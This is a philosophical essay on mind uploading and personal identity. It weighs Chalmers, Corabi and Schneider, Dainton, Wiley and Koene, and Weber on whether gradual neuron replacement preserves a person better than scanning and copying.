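Even if all four steps hold, they show only that an unbroken stream of consciousness is enough for survival, not that survival requires one. Dave goes to sleep about three thousand times during the 100 months of the original story. If every break in consciousness were fatal, he would be dead long before the second operation. Dainton's theory of continuity is meant to explain how a person survives such breaks.

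### From years to an instant

If Dave can survive a process that takes years, Chalmers does not see why hours should be different in principle, or minutes, or even seconds. The limit is instant destructive uploading. That gives him an argument for a much bolder conclusion:

1. Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading, he survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.
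3. So Dave survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.

A similar argument applies to teletransportation. If you survive the gradual replacement of all your matter, perhaps you also survive its replacement in an instant.

The change of speed might begin to matter when the surgeon replaces large parts of the brain at once. If Dave's brain has 10¹¹ neurons and the process takes ten hours, the surgeon must replace about 2.8 million neurons every second, or about 0.0003 percent of the brain every tenth of a second. If the process takes ten seconds, the surgeon replaces 1 percent every tenth of a second, as much as in a month in the original story. Chalmers admits that the case for continuity is less secure once the pieces become large enough. But he thinks that if we accept that Dave survives an upload lasting minutes, it is hard to say why one lasting seconds would kill him.

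The speeding-up argument also proceeds by small steps, but its last step isn't small. As long as the surgeon replaces the neurons one after another, Dave's brain is at some point half neurons and half silicon, which never happens if the surgeon replaces them all at once. The limit of a sequence can lack a property that every member has. For example, the numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. Chalmers allows that instant uploading might be different from the gradual procedures, though he does not think this is obvious.

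The difference might appear even before the limit. A neuron takes roughly a millisecond to fire. If the whole replacement took a millionth of a second, a half-silicon brain would exist for a moment, but no signal would have time to pass between the old half and the new one.

### The ship of Theseus

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that these intermediate systems are vital to carrying identity from the old brain to the new one. People often think about the ship of Theseus this way. If sailors replace its planks one by one over many years, it is natural to say that they still have the same ship, and this seems plausible even if they finish within days or minutes. But an exact duplicate built from new timber is arguably a new ship.

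Weber offers an explanation of the difference. After a new part has worked alongside the others for a while, it becomes one of the old parts, and the next replacement joins an object that already includes it. If someone replaces everything at once, the new parts have nothing to join. In the same way, each of Dave's chips becomes part of a working brain, while the parts of an instant upload start out together as something new. This gives pessimists about instant uploading a reason to support their intuition, although other philosophers deny that the speed or method of replacement can matter.

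Chalmers doubts how much we can learn about people from ships. The question about the ship seems partly verbal, because once we know which planks went where, all that seems left is to decide what to call "the same ship". But how other people choose to talk does not seem to settle whether you will wake up after an operation.

The ship also poses a problem for the idea of surviving gradual replacement. Thomas Hobbes asked what would happen if someone kept the old planks and reassembled them. In a passage that Novy (2008) quotes, Hobbes says that this ship would also "without doubt" be the original, so two ships would be numerically identical to one, which is absurd. In *Hobbes' Ship of Theseus*, Lundgren (2025) uses this puzzle to examine the limits of surviving gradual replacement.

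If Dave's surgeon kept all his neurons alive and later reassembled them, a biological theorist could say that the reassembled brain is Dave's and that Dave₁₀₀ is an impostor. But if the surgeon had thrown the neurons away, Dave₁₀₀ would have no rival. His claim to be Dave would then depend on what the surgeon did with the old neurons, and that kind of dependence made closest-continuer theories hard to accept. An optimist can answer that Dave₁₀₀, unlike any ship, has an unbroken stream of consciousness going back to before the first operation. That seems to be the better defense, but it relies on the fourth step of the continuity argument and no longer on the comparison with ships.

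### Chalmers's verdict on each method

The argument from gradual uploading supports optimism about destructive uploading, and the argument about BioDave and DigiDave supports pessimism, so they can't both be sound. Chalmers's instincts favor optimism, but he is unsure, and in his 2014 version he says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

He is more definite about gradual uploading. He is confident that it is the safest form and reasonably confident that it is a form of survival. If he had to choose between gradual uploading and staying in an increasingly slow biological body, he would be happy to upload.

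The claim about safety is easier to defend than the claim about survival. Dave₁₀₀ has all the psychological links to Dave that an instant upload would have, as well as an unbroken stream of consciousness. If psychological links are enough for survival, both methods work, but if survival also requires continuity, only the gradual one does. This comparison covers only identity, and replacing every neuron in a living brain could easily be medically more dangerous than an instant upload.

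Chalmers takes a similar view of enhancement. He thinks he could survive even a change to a completely different cognitive architecture if engineers overhauled his mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

He recognizes that gradual uploading may not arrive in his lifetime, so he also considers having his brain frozen. If later technology revived the brain, he thinks it would be natural to see this as waking from a long coma, and he could then upload gradually. If technicians made an upload from the frozen brain without reviving it, whether he survived would depend on the same unsettled questions as in ordinary destructive or nondestructive uploading.

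Reconstructive uploading depends on those questions too, but it raises an extra worry. If Chalmers had an exact twin, an upload reconstructed from Chalmers's records would fit the twin equally well. One could say the upload is Chalmers because the brain scans came from him, but if the twin's scans were identical, it is hard to believe that opening the twin's file instead would bring back a different person.

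## Why do Corabi and Schneider doubt that anyone could survive uploading?

Chalmers is more confident about gradual uploading than about any other kind, but the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider think it fails for the same reasons as the rest. In *The Metaphysics of Uploading*, Corabi and Schneider (2012) start from general questions about what objects are and how they last through time, then ask whether a person could do what surviving an upload would require. Warby (2021), in *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, a doctoral thesis on what minds and persons must be like for uploading to work, cites their paper as one of the few works that address these questions directly.

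### What a thing is, and how it lasts

A ripe tomato is red, round and soft. On the *substance* view, there is also something that has the redness, roundness and softness. On the *bundle* view there is nothing further, and the tomato just is its properties, occurring together. (Chalmers calls the first the "substrate" view, which can be confusing, because writers on uploading also use "substrate" for the material that a mind runs on.)

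If people are substances, a scan records your properties but does not capture the thing that has them. A computer that acquires the same properties then looks like a second thing that resembles you. The bundle view is more favorable to survival, since a computer with all your mental properties might seem to have everything there was to you. But two tomatoes can be exactly alike and still be separate things. A bundle theorist therefore needs something to distinguish one tomato's redness from the other's, such as its location or history, and an upload differs from you in both.

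The other background question is how things persist. On the *three-dimensional* view, a thing is wholly present whenever it exists, so when you shake a friend's hand, all of your friend is in the room. On the *four-dimensional* view, a thing has different parts at different times, so you meet only today's part of your friend, who also has parts in childhood and old age. David Lewis used this view to explain how two people could share a past.

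A variant of the second view, called *stage theory*, identifies you with one momentary part. Goff argues for it in *Am I a Spacetime Worm?* on the grounds that a "worm" stretched across eighty years of his life is not having the experience he is having right now. Baber, who asks whether a material person could be resurrected, also prefers stage theory. On this theory, you are not identical to any later stage, even the one that exists tomorrow morning.

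These views imply different conditions for surviving uploading. If people are three-dimensional, the whole of Dave must be in the clinic and later in the computer. If they are four-dimensional, the stages before and after the procedure only have to belong to one person, and a gap between them need not matter. If people are stages, nobody is strictly identical to anyone tomorrow, and what matters is whether the upload is as good a successor to Dave as the person who would otherwise have woken up in his bed.

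Chalmers has no firm opinion on these questions and suspects that they may have no determinate answers. He also observes, as Corabi and Schneider acknowledge, that their central arguments do not depend on the answers. Even if that is right, their argument against destructive uploading is much more persuasive if people are three-dimensional substances.

### Getting to America without crossing the Pacific

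Suppose technicians in Australia scan and destroy Chalmers's brain, and an upload starts running in the United States. If the upload is Chalmers, he was in one country and then in the other without being anywhere in between. Corabi and Schneider argue that objects do not behave this way and that the upload is therefore not Chalmers.

We use the same principle to tell things apart in everyday life. If your mug was on the desk a second ago, a mug just like it that is in the kitchen now is a different mug.

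In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik apply the principle to Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who tries to escape a brain tumor by uploading. The scan copies his brain precisely, but he wakes up on the operating table, still in his old body. For Jake to have become the upload, his consciousness would have had to move into a computer while his brain stayed where it was. The upload would also be made of entirely different stuff.

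An optimist might answer that the signal carrying the scan does cross the Pacific. Goldwater's reply concerns a faxed letter. If the letter were a material object that traveled with the signal, it would consist first of paper, then of radio waves, and then of paper again. On the way it would be invisible and almost weightless, and would move at close to the speed of light. He finds it implausible that a material object could change so radically and then change back, and it is even harder to believe that Chalmers could.

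Chalmers replies that some objects do jump. By his account, Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713. He doesn't know the details, but a decree could have moved it instantly, without the university passing through the places in between. One can also imagine that it was in both towns for a while, or briefly in neither. A database can jump too, since a company that copies one to a server abroad and erases the original still has the same database.

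Corabi and Schneider might say that people are fundamental entities, while universities and databases depend on more basic things. Chalmers thinks they cannot use this reply, because they intend their arguments to work for materialists, who do not regard people as fundamental. If people were nonphysical souls, there would be little reason to expect them to move the way physical objects do.

Yale and the database show that some objects can jump, but a person could be a nonfundamental object and still be more like a kidney than a university. A decree can move Yale because a university's location depends largely on what people agree. A database can jump because we identify it by its contents. But if someone destroyed a kidney in Sydney and built a perfect replica in Boston, nobody would say that the kidney had gone to Boston.

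The argument therefore depends on whether people are more like kidneys or databases, which optimists and pessimists already dispute. Olson says optimism rests on the widely held assumption that psychological continuity is enough for a person to survive. An upload could have that continuity without following a continuous path through space. The behavior of mugs does not give Corabi and Schneider the independent reason they need to think that survival requires more.

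Baber discusses Dean Zimmerman's "Falling Elevator Model", a speculative account of how even a material, three-dimensional person might live on in a resurrected state. Baber regards it as a just-so story and thinks Christian materialists would do better with stage theory.

Distance may not be the real problem. Suppose the technicians destroy Dave's brain in a scan and, a moment later, start the upload on a chip inside the same skull. Someone who thought Dave died in the long-distance case would probably think he died here too, even though he has not jumped anywhere, because a machine has replaced his whole brain at once. The stronger objection is that the upload is made of different stuff. This objection concerns sudden replacement, and it leaves open whether slow replacement would be any better.

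### The moment of assembly

Corabi and Schneider think that slow replacement has the same flaw. However long the procedure takes, they expect a "dramatic moment at which the data is assembled by the computer host" and the isomorph comes into existence. Before that moment there is a brain, or what remains of one, and a growing collection of data, and afterwards there is a new system somewhere else. If they are right, slow replacement only delays the gap.

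Chalmers suspects that Corabi and Schneider have misunderstood the procedure. In gradual uploading as he describes it, a working system is present throughout, and any change in the person's location happens one neuron at a time.

Goldwater, who denies that replacing parts counts as uploading, thinks the misunderstanding is natural. If a source sends data to a separate receiver, an intelligent system built there would presumably become conscious only once it had enough data or processing, whereas replacing the parts of a single thing requires no such threshold.

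Which of them is right depends on what the devices do after they have copied a neuron. Suppose each device destroys its neuron and sends a description to a computer, which stores the descriptions until it has them all. Halfway through, the patient has half a brain and the computer has an inactive file. This is destructive scanning done slowly, and it does end with a moment of assembly. But if each device takes over its neuron's work immediately, as in Chalmers's version, there is never a stored file that has to be run later.

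Chalmers's version can still involve some jumping through space. If the devices leave the processing to a computer in another city, halfway through the operation half of Dave's thinking happens in his skull and half far away, with none in between. This is odd, but each step changes only a tiny part of the system, and ordinary objects survive the gain and loss of small parts. If the silicon stays inside the skull, there is no spatial gap, so it is hard to see how the discontinuity argument could apply.

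The objection applies more strongly to what Dave might do afterwards. Schneider and Mandik describe the life people hope to have after uploading, with sushi in Tokyo at six o'clock and wine in the Napa Valley by half past seven, using a rented android body in each place. Even if Dave had replaced his neurons one by one, he could only live like this by sending his data from one machine to another, and each trip would have its own moment of assembly. Someone who chose gradual uploading because they distrusted scanning and copying would have the same reason never to travel this way.

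### A stream of consciousness in two places

Corabi and Schneider also have a formal argument against gradual uploading. It is aimed at the idea that a person survives because their consciousness continues without a break. They imagine uploading a single person gradually to two locations. Chalmers quotes only the first premise, but the argument presumably continues along these lines:

1. If gradual uploading preserves the continuity of a person's consciousness, then it could do so in several places at once.
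2. If a person's consciousness could continue in several places at once, then its continuing is not enough to make a later being the same person.
3. So if gradual uploading preserves the continuity of a person's consciousness, that is not enough to make the upload the same person.

The second premise relies on the branching objection, which holds that several distinct beings could not all be Dave. If continuity does not make each of them Dave, it is hard to see why it would make one of them Dave when there is only one.

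Someone could also use the first premise to argue that, if it is absurd for one person's consciousness to continue in two places, gradual uploading cannot preserve its continuity. Either way, Chalmers would lose his argument that Dave survives because his stream of consciousness is unbroken.

Chalmers finds the first premise much less obvious than Corabi and Schneider do. An upload made gradually is not built up from nothing, and at every stage the new parts have to work together with what is left of the brain. Suppose the surgeon has replaced 1 percent of Dave's brain and wants that 1 percent to exist in both London and Tokyo. There are three ways this could go:

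- The brain uses only the London circuit, and the Tokyo circuit is a backup that has no effect on it. The Tokyo circuit is then not part of the system that carries Dave's consciousness.
- Both circuits send the brain the same signals, although either would have been enough. Chalmers thinks it is most natural to regard this as one system with a spare part, and not as two systems.
- The circuits start out as spares for each other, but the surgeon eventually separates them, so that two complete and independent systems result. Each has a sort of continuity with the original Dave.

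Real duplication occurs only in the third case, which Chalmers treats as fission. He compares it to slowly splitting someone's brain while they are conscious, and gives the same reply he gives for fission, that a person can keep much of what matters without numerical identity. On this view, uploading adds no difficulties beyond those of fission.

His doubts do little on their own to undermine the first premise. If someone can run every part of Dave's new brain in duplicate, they only have to cut the connection between the two sets once the last neuron is gone. The third case therefore seems about as possible as gradual uploading, and Corabi and Schneider can keep their premise.

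The comparison with brain splitting is a better reply. If surgeons could divide a conscious brain, the continuity of an ordinary person's consciousness could also be duplicated. By the same reasoning, that continuity would not be enough to make you the person who started reading this sentence. If the argument counts against surviving uploading, it counts equally against ordinary survival.

Corabi and Schneider could accept this and say that continuity of consciousness never kept anyone in existence. On this view, you are the person who started the sentence because you are the same material thing, and a surgeon who replaces your brain with silicon removes most of that thing. This position is consistent, but the duplication argument does not support it. The argument shows at most that an unbroken stream of consciousness does not guarantee identity. A better criterion might still be based on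 the brain, the mind or something else.

### The reply of 2014

Chalmers's essay on uploading appeared again in Blackford and Broderick's 2014 collection *Intelligence Unbound*, followed by Pigliucci's criticism and a new chapter by Corabi and Schneider, "If You Upload, Will You Survive?". According to the chapter's abstract, they answer Chalmers's objections and keep both of their conclusions. They find considerable reason for pessimism about instant destructive uploading, and good reason for pessimism about gradual uploading because "exactly the same issues" arise there. They consider it plausible, given the metaphysical background, that you would not survive, but they do not claim to have proved it.

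The abstract's claim about gradual uploading is hard to accept as true of every version of the procedure. The same issues arise if the procedure ends by sending data to a new host, but they don't arise, or not in the same form, if chips take over one at a time inside the skull.

In the chapter, Corabi and Schneider doubt both that uploading would preserve identity and that it would produce "continuations" of the original person. Continuations seem to be successors who carry a person's life forward without being numerically identical to them. If so, Corabi and Schneider reject even this weaker alternative to identity, which is roughly what Chalmers offers in the case of fission.

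An argument about paths through space is poorly suited to supporting this stronger claim. Parfit's psychological relation can hold between distinct people and can have any cause, so a successor does not have to travel from where you were. Anyone who denies that an upload continues your life in this weaker sense has to argue that Parfit is wrong about what matters, for example by claiming that what matters is having the same brain.

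### Is a person a pattern?

Many people who expect to survive uploading would say that the discussion of paths is irrelevant because a person is a pattern of information. The pattern persists as the body's atoms are replaced, so it should be able to persist in silicon too. Damien Broderick suggests something similar in his introduction to *Intelligence Unbound*, and Goldwater cites Ray Kurzweil as describing people as patterns.

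Schneider has criticized this view repeatedly, including in her book *Artificial You* (2019). In her chapter with Mandik, she argues against the version on which the mind is a program. A program, like an equation, is an abstract object. It has no location, causes nothing, and does not change or exist in time. Wiping an equation off a blackboard destroys the inscription, not the equation. Minds are different, because we can tell by introspection that time passes for us, and our thoughts cause other events and happen in particular places. So a mind is at most an instantiation of a program, a physical thing that runs it.

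Mandik defends the opposite view in the same chapter. He argues that much of what we think and want is abstract. You can want a sloop without wanting any particular sloop. What it is like to see a patch of red can also be exactly the same on two occasions. If what matters about having your mind is abstract in this way, an upload running beside the original would not be a second mind, just as a second copy of a novel is not a second story.

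Schneider's argument is stronger than Mandik's here. Mandik's examples show that people can share the content of a desire or the character of an experience, but not that the desire itself is abstract. If you and a stranger both want a sloop, your desire may lead you to call a boatyard while the stranger's leads to nothing. The two desires have the same content but different effects, as one would expect of separate events in separate minds.

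However, her argument does not rule out uploading. Warby suggests that a person is a process that the body carries out, rather than the body itself or an abstract program. Processes happen in time and have effects, so Schneider's objections to abstract objects do not apply to them. At least some processes can also move from one place to another without following a path between them. Two players can pause a game of chess in London, fly to Tokyo, and finish the same game there on a different board. If a mind is a process of this kind, it could perhaps stop in a brain and resume in a computer.

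But two pairs of players could set up the same position on two boards and play on to different results, and the position does not determine which is the original game. Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload*, considers this sort of problem more serious than any doubt about whether machines can be conscious. Uploading assumes that we could still count minds and tell them apart after reducing them to formal patterns. With chess, we can settle the matter by agreement or decide that it isn't worth settling, but Dave is unlikely to accept either response when the question is which of two uploads he will be.

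Enhancement is also a problem for a strict pattern view. Chalmers wants to upload partly to become faster and more intelligent, which would change his pattern. If he is that exact pattern, a successful enhancement would end his existence, just as a failed scan would. A defender can say that he survives as long as each version is sufficiently like the one before and develops from it. But then survival depends partly on causal history, as in Walker's account of types, and the defender has to explain why a scan and a radio signal are the right kind of history.

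Schneider can sound more certain than these arguments justify. She told *Nautilus*, in *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done*, that it would be silly to claim that you can upload your consciousness. She and Mandik are more careful in their chapter, where they describe both the view that minds are physical objects and the view that they are abstract entities as very controversial. They also allow that Parfit may be right and that there may be no identity to preserve, in which case someone might still upload because they thought it would be good for a psychological duplicate to exist.

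## Is gradual replacement safer than scanning and copying?

Suppose a surgeon has replaced all of Dave's neurons, one at a time, with artificial ones. Engineers could instead have scanned and destroyed his brain, then built the same artificial brain from the scan, down to the last atom. Anyone who thinks that Dave survives the first procedure but dies in the second has to explain why it matters how the artificial brain was made.

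Some people trust gradual uploading but suspect that a scan only produces a copy. Weber calls this combination of views *selective optimism*. Barry Dainton's theory of continuity gives one reason for holding it, and Weber gives another. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who both belong to organizations that promote brain preservation or emulation, think it is a mistake.

### How experiences join into a stream

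Most philosophers who tie survival to the mind think it depends on psychological continuity. Dainton, in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), argues that the flow of experience from one moment to the next is a better guide to survival. As long as that flow continues, we can easily imagine surviving even the most dramatic psychological changes. If a machine erased your memories while you listened to a long note on a cello, it would be hard to believe that at some point you stopped hearing the note and someone else started.

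In a puzzle by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a scientist says he will torture you tomorrow, but will first replace your memories with another person's. Most people would still be afraid. But if the scientist describes a similar procedure as two people swapping bodies, they tend to think they would move with their memories into the other body and escape the pain. Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* (2005), think the puzzle loses its force once we distinguish psychological continuity from continuity of experience, and that survival depends on the second.

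The basic link in Dainton's theory is co-consciousness, the relation between experiences that someone has together. "Co-consciousness", a review of his earlier book *Stream of Consciousness*, gives the example of feeling a pain in your foot while listening to music. The pain and the music are parts of one experience.

The same relation holds over short stretches of time. If you hear the notes C, D and E, you hear C giving way to D and D giving way to E. D connects C to E, even though you may no longer be hearing C when E begins. A stream of consciousness is a chain of such links, and it can last for hours even though each link is brief. Dainton can describe these links without saying whose experiences they are, so he can use them to explain what makes someone the same person over time without assuming the answer.

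Two of his thought experiments resemble the two kinds of uploading. In the first, artificial devices replace your cells while you stay conscious. He thinks you would survive but no longer be an animal, and he uses this to argue against biological theories of identity. In the second, someone makes a complete map of your cells and builds replicas with your psychology, which he takes as a reason to doubt that psychological continuity is enough for survival.

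In his symposium paper *On singularities and simulations*, Dainton (2012) applies the theory to uploading. According to Chalmers, Dainton concludes that gradual uploading preserves the person but destructive uploading does not.

### Across dreamless sleep

Streams of consciousness stop every night, but people do not seem to die in their sleep. Dainton (2015), in *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, therefore rejects the view that a subject of experience must always be conscious. According to his *C-theory*, subjects are nothing more than capacities for consciousness, and these capacities remain when they are not in use.

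That leaves the question of what makes this morning's capacity the same as last night's. Let A be your last experience before you fell asleep and B your first after waking. As Chalmers summarizes the test:

A and B are *C-continuous* if and only if they would have belonged to a single stream of consciousness had the systems that existed between them been conscious throughout.

Your brain lay in bed all night and could have been awake. If it had been, your experience would presumably have continued from when you went to bed to when you got up, so you are the person who went to bed.

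Gradual uploading passes the same test even under anesthetic. At every stage Dave has a working brain, partly neural and partly silicon, that could have been conscious. In destructive uploading, only a stored scan exists for a time, and the scan could not have had experiences. The upload's first experience would therefore belong to a new subject, even if it came only a second after Dave's last.

Dainton says in *The Phenomenal Self* that you survive if your range of potential experiences stays the same, "even if one's brain has been turned into a lump of silicates". William Uzgalis, who quotes the passage in a review, objects that many people may have the same range of potential experiences, and so would a replica. After a gap, the range alone could not show which of them was you.

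This is a good objection to the passage alone, but the full theory also requires that the two capacities could have fed into one stream of consciousness. Your experiences would not have flowed into your replica's, however alike you are. It is harder to explain why they would have flowed into your own experiences the next morning. The obvious explanation is that the same brain was there all night. If Dainton has to give that explanation, his theory depends more on physical continuity than it first appears to.

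Chalmers doubts the test for a different reason. He thinks one can consistently say that an unbroken stream has one subject but would have had two if something had interrupted it. If so, we cannot infer what happened with the gap from what would have happened without it. A fire that burns all night is the same fire in the morning. If it goes out and someone lights it again, it may be a new fire, even though there would have been only one if it had kept burning.

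Dainton could reply that the capacity lasts through the night, and that imagining the sleeper awake is only a way to check whether it is the same capacity. This reply works well for ordinary sleep, but it is less reassuring if a surgeon replaces all of Dave's neurons in ten minutes while he is under anesthetic. Much of the theory's appeal comes from how hard it is to imagine disappearing in the middle of an experience, but Dave has no experiences during the operation, and the thing that has the capacity is changing the whole time.

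Chalmers's other doubt is that nonphysical selves might swap partway through an unbroken stream of consciousness. To state this doubt, he has to describe the stream without assuming whose it is. He uses *q-continuity*, continuity between experiences that may or may not belong to the same subject. It is modeled on Parfit's "q-memory", a memory-like state that might come from someone else's past. Chalmers also uses q-continuity to answer Dainton, who had pointed out that if continuity settles who survives, there is nothing further to know.

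For the same reason, he does not rule out that a person could survive destructive uploading, since Parfit's psychological links might be enough for survival. He still regards gradual uploading as safer.

Continuity may also preserve less than people want. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, argues that being a subject of experience is not enough to be a person, and that continuity of experience is not enough to survive as the *same* person. If a botched gradual upload kept Dave's stream of consciousness going but left him with only a few simple sensations, he might still exist in some sense, but this would hardly be the survival he wanted.

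### Patients with silent brains

People who think survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness often say that sleep and anesthesia do not stop the brain's activity completely. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, replies that some patients have recovered even after all measurable activity stopped. Brain activity effectively stops at around 21°C, according to Wiley, but people have survived drowning in very cold water after their bodies cooled to between 13.0 and 13.7°C. Nobody thinks that these patients died and that someone else woke up.

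Wiley then imagines that survival depends on staying above some threshold, say 12°C. According to hospital records, Alice fell below it and Bob did not. For decades everyone, including Alice, believes she is a copy. Near the end of their lives, someone finds that both measurements were wrong and that Bob was the copy. Since the supposed difference between them never had any effect, Wiley concludes that we should not believe in it.

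That conclusion does not follow. If someone secretly switches your coin for one exactly like it, the switch may never have any effect either, but there is still a fact about which coin was yours. The medical cases are stronger evidence, but they count against theories that require uninterrupted brain activity. The C-theory requires only a capacity for experience, and a brain at 13°C may need little more than warming to produce experience again.

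Dainton has considered allowing "defective" capacities for consciousness, so that a person survives as long as fairly minor changes would restore consciousness. Presumably warming a brain is a minor change and building a new one from a scan of its slices is not, which gives him a reason to treat Wiley's patients differently from destructive uploads. But reviving a brain after centuries in a freezer falls in between, and it is hard to see where to draw the line.

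Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, criticizes the argument that an upload must be someone else because, after a nondestructive scan, you would still be looking out of your own eyes. Wiley argues that this assumes from the start that "you" refers to the person in the old body. The person in the computer would also remember lying down for the scan and would think the procedure had worked. Wiley prefers to say that one person has branched into two, neither more original than the other.

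The complaint is fair, but Dainton can avoid the circularity by asking which later experiences flow directly out of the ones Dave was having during the scan. BioDave's do, whereas DigiDave's first experience began when someone started a program and did not flow out of any earlier experience.

Wiley also points out that a child carried to bed asleep wakes up in a different place, and that someone who puts on a virtual reality headset seems to jump to another place while awake. Neither becomes a different person, so survival does not require a continuous sense of where one is. But Dainton's theory does not require that either. In the headset, one scene follows another within the same stream of consciousness.

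### A series of cases from replacement to scanning

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, try to connect the two procedures through a series of intermediate cases. They assume every procedure works perfectly and ends with the same artificial brain, and they set aside cases in which the original brain survives.

In the middle of their series is *instantaneous replacement*. As in nanotransfer, a tiny device learns to do the work of each neuron, but here someone flips a master switch and all the devices take over at once. The argument has two halves:

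1. There is no difference that matters between instantaneous replacement and scanning and copying.
2. There is no difference that matters between slow replacement and instantaneous replacement.
3. So there is no difference that matters between slow replacement and scanning and copying.

The two procedures differ first in distance. A scan can put the new brain across the room or in another city, while gradual replacement keeps the devices inside Dave's head. But a device cannot occupy exactly the same place as the neuron it replaces. Their centers are roughly 10 to 100 micrometers apart, so even gradual replacement moves the neuron's work a short distance. We can then imagine cases in which the new brain is a centimeter away, a meter away, or on another planet.

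If Dave survives the shortest jump but not the longest, then either there is an exact distance at which he stops surviving, or he survives less and less as the distance grows. An exact cutoff seems arbitrary. Wiley and Koene also find it suspicious that people want to put it between distances too small for us to notice and those we deal with every day, since aliens of a different size might put it somewhere else.

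If Dave's survival declined gradually with distance, two identical artificial brains would contain different mixtures of Dave and a new person only because one was farther from the operating table. It is also unclear what it would mean to bring 30 percent of a new person into existence. Wiley and Koene conclude that distance makes no difference.

They also add up all the small jumps in gradual replacement and get hundreds or even thousands of kilometers. With 10¹¹ neurons and 10 micrometers per neuron, the total would be 1,000 kilometers. They then ask why anyone should worry about moving a few meters across a room. But nothing has traveled the total distance, just as nobody travels a kilometer when a thousand people each step one meter to the left.

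The second half is about speed and resembles Chalmers's speeding-up argument. Replacing about 10,000 neurons per second would take around 100 days, and replacing a million per second about a day. At the extreme, the surgeon replaces all of them at once. If the rate matters, then again either there is an exact rate at which Dave stops surviving, or he survives less and less as the rate increases. An effect of the rate on his survival would not show up in the finished brain, so Wiley and Koene think the simpler theory is that the rate has no effect.

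They conclude that we survive either both procedures or neither. They favor the view that we survive both, and like Walker they compare a person to a book with many copies. But a pessimist could accept the same argument and conclude that gradual replacement kills. Corabi and Schneider would probably accept that conclusion, since they think gradual uploading has the same problems as instant uploading.

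The argument assumes that only distance and speed change. But in scanning and copying, technicians first stop the brain, so for a while no working brain exists, whereas in instantaneous replacement the devices take over from a brain that is still running. Wiley and Koene could add a series of increasingly long delays and ask where the cutoff falls. Dainton can place it between no gap in the capacity for consciousness and any gap at all, which isn't arbitrary.

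Speed also combines how many neurons the surgeon replaces at a time with how long she waits between replacements. She could replace the whole brain in an hour, one neuron at a time, or take a year, replacing one half in January and the other in December. Nearly all of the old brain is still there for the new part to work with when she replaces one neuron, and none of it is when she replaces everything at once. This difference does not depend on human size or on the speed of human perception.

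Finally, Weber thinks Wiley and Koene seem to assume that whether someone persists depends only on what the earlier and later things are like in themselves. The case of Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin showed that this cannot be right. Once we accept that the causal connection between them matters, two identical brains can have different claims to be Dave because they came about in different ways.

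### Immanent causation

Weber starts with ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's worn parts over the years, you still have the same car. If the mechanics throw away every part overnight and build the same model from new ones, you have a new car. Almost everyone makes this distinction, and it conflicts with the general claim that the rate of replacement never matters. Wiley and Koene say their view is simpler, but Weber answers that they would need an extra explanation of why people are so different from cars.

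Still, it would be strange if speed mattered in itself, since fast replacement, seen up close, might look just like slow replacement played at a higher speed. Weber's answer is that speed is only a sign of *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier states produce its own later states. Causation between one thing and another is called *transeunt*.

An oak's shape this summer is largely a result of its shape last summer, because the new growth comes from the old branches. This is immanent causation, in which a thing causes its own later state. If a sculptor makes an exact bronze copy of the oak, the causation is transeunt, because the bronze's shape depends on the oak's only through the sculptor, who looked at one thing and made another.

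Weber thinks an object can last only if there is enough immanent causation between its earlier and later stages. Suppose one of Michelangelo's statues has crumbled away over the centuries. Weber thinks that even if we put all the original matter back exactly as it was, we would have made a replica. But when a watchmaker takes a watch apart and puts it back together, most people would say the customer gets the same watch back, although the reassembled watch exists mainly because of what the watchmaker did. Unlike an upload made from a scan, however, the watch keeps its original parts.

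Speed comes in through Weber's idea that a new part becomes an old one after working alongside the others for a while. He illustrates this with an object made of 100 equal parts, in which a new part becomes an old one after three units of time. The level of immanent causation is the share of old parts among those that produce the object's next state:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Time needed to replace all 100 | Level of immanent causation |
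| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 units | 97% |
| 5 | 20 units | 85% |
| 10 | 10 units | 70% |
| All at once | None | 0% |

In the first row, for instance, the three newest parts have not yet become old ones, so 97 of the 100 have. The model leads to a simple formula. If the whole replacement takes time T, and a new part needs time d to become an old one, then once the process is under way the level is

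1 − d/T

as long as d is shorter than T. What matters is how long the replacement takes compared with the time a new part needs to settle in.

Nobody knows what d is for brains, and Weber does not give a figure. He says that artificial neurons become old parts as they take an active role in the brain's workings. If that takes a hundredth of a second, a ten-second replacement would keep the level at 99.9 percent. If it takes a week, a ten-hour replacement would end with every artificial neuron still new and the level at zero. Weber's theory therefore gives a reason why slower replacement is safer, but it does not yet establish how slow Dave's replacement would need to be.

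### Does the same brain have to last?

If Weber is right about objects, gradual replacement involves one piece of mental hardware that slowly turns from a biological brain into a silicon one. Instantaneous replacement involves two pieces, because it destroys the first brain and puts another in its place, and scanning and copying also involves two. This leaves open whether Dave needs to keep the same piece of hardware.

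On the *narrow* psychological view, he does, because his later mental states must come from his earlier ones through a brain that continues to exist. On the *wide* view, any cause will do, as Parfit thought. Weber relies on the narrow view, which he says is arguably the standard theory of personal identity, if any theory is. He adds that some biological theorists could agree with him, because they think an organism survives as long as its brain does.

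Someone who accepts the wide view can agree with everything Weber says about cars and oaks and still not mind being scanned. Immanent causation distinguishes gradual replacement from scanning, but it doesn't explain why the difference should matter to someone who cares about memories and plans. Weber says only that he would choose gradual replacement over the alternatives and does not think this irrational. He doesn't claim to have proved that a person would survive it.

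His argument, as stated, also has a gap. He says that survival requires a continuing brain, that gradual replacement provides one, and that a person can therefore survive gradual replacement. But meeting one necessary condition is not enough if there are others. The views he draws on also hold that a person survives as long as their brain exists and supports their mental life. With that stronger premise the argument works, provided the silicon neurons are conscious in the way Chalmers thinks.

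Wiley and Koene's middle case is a test for the theory. Before the switch, each device has been monitoring its neuron, so its first active state depends on what that neuron was doing, and the old brain causally affects the new one. Weber has to say that this is one thing copying another, because the devices have only been monitoring and are not yet parts of Dave's brain.

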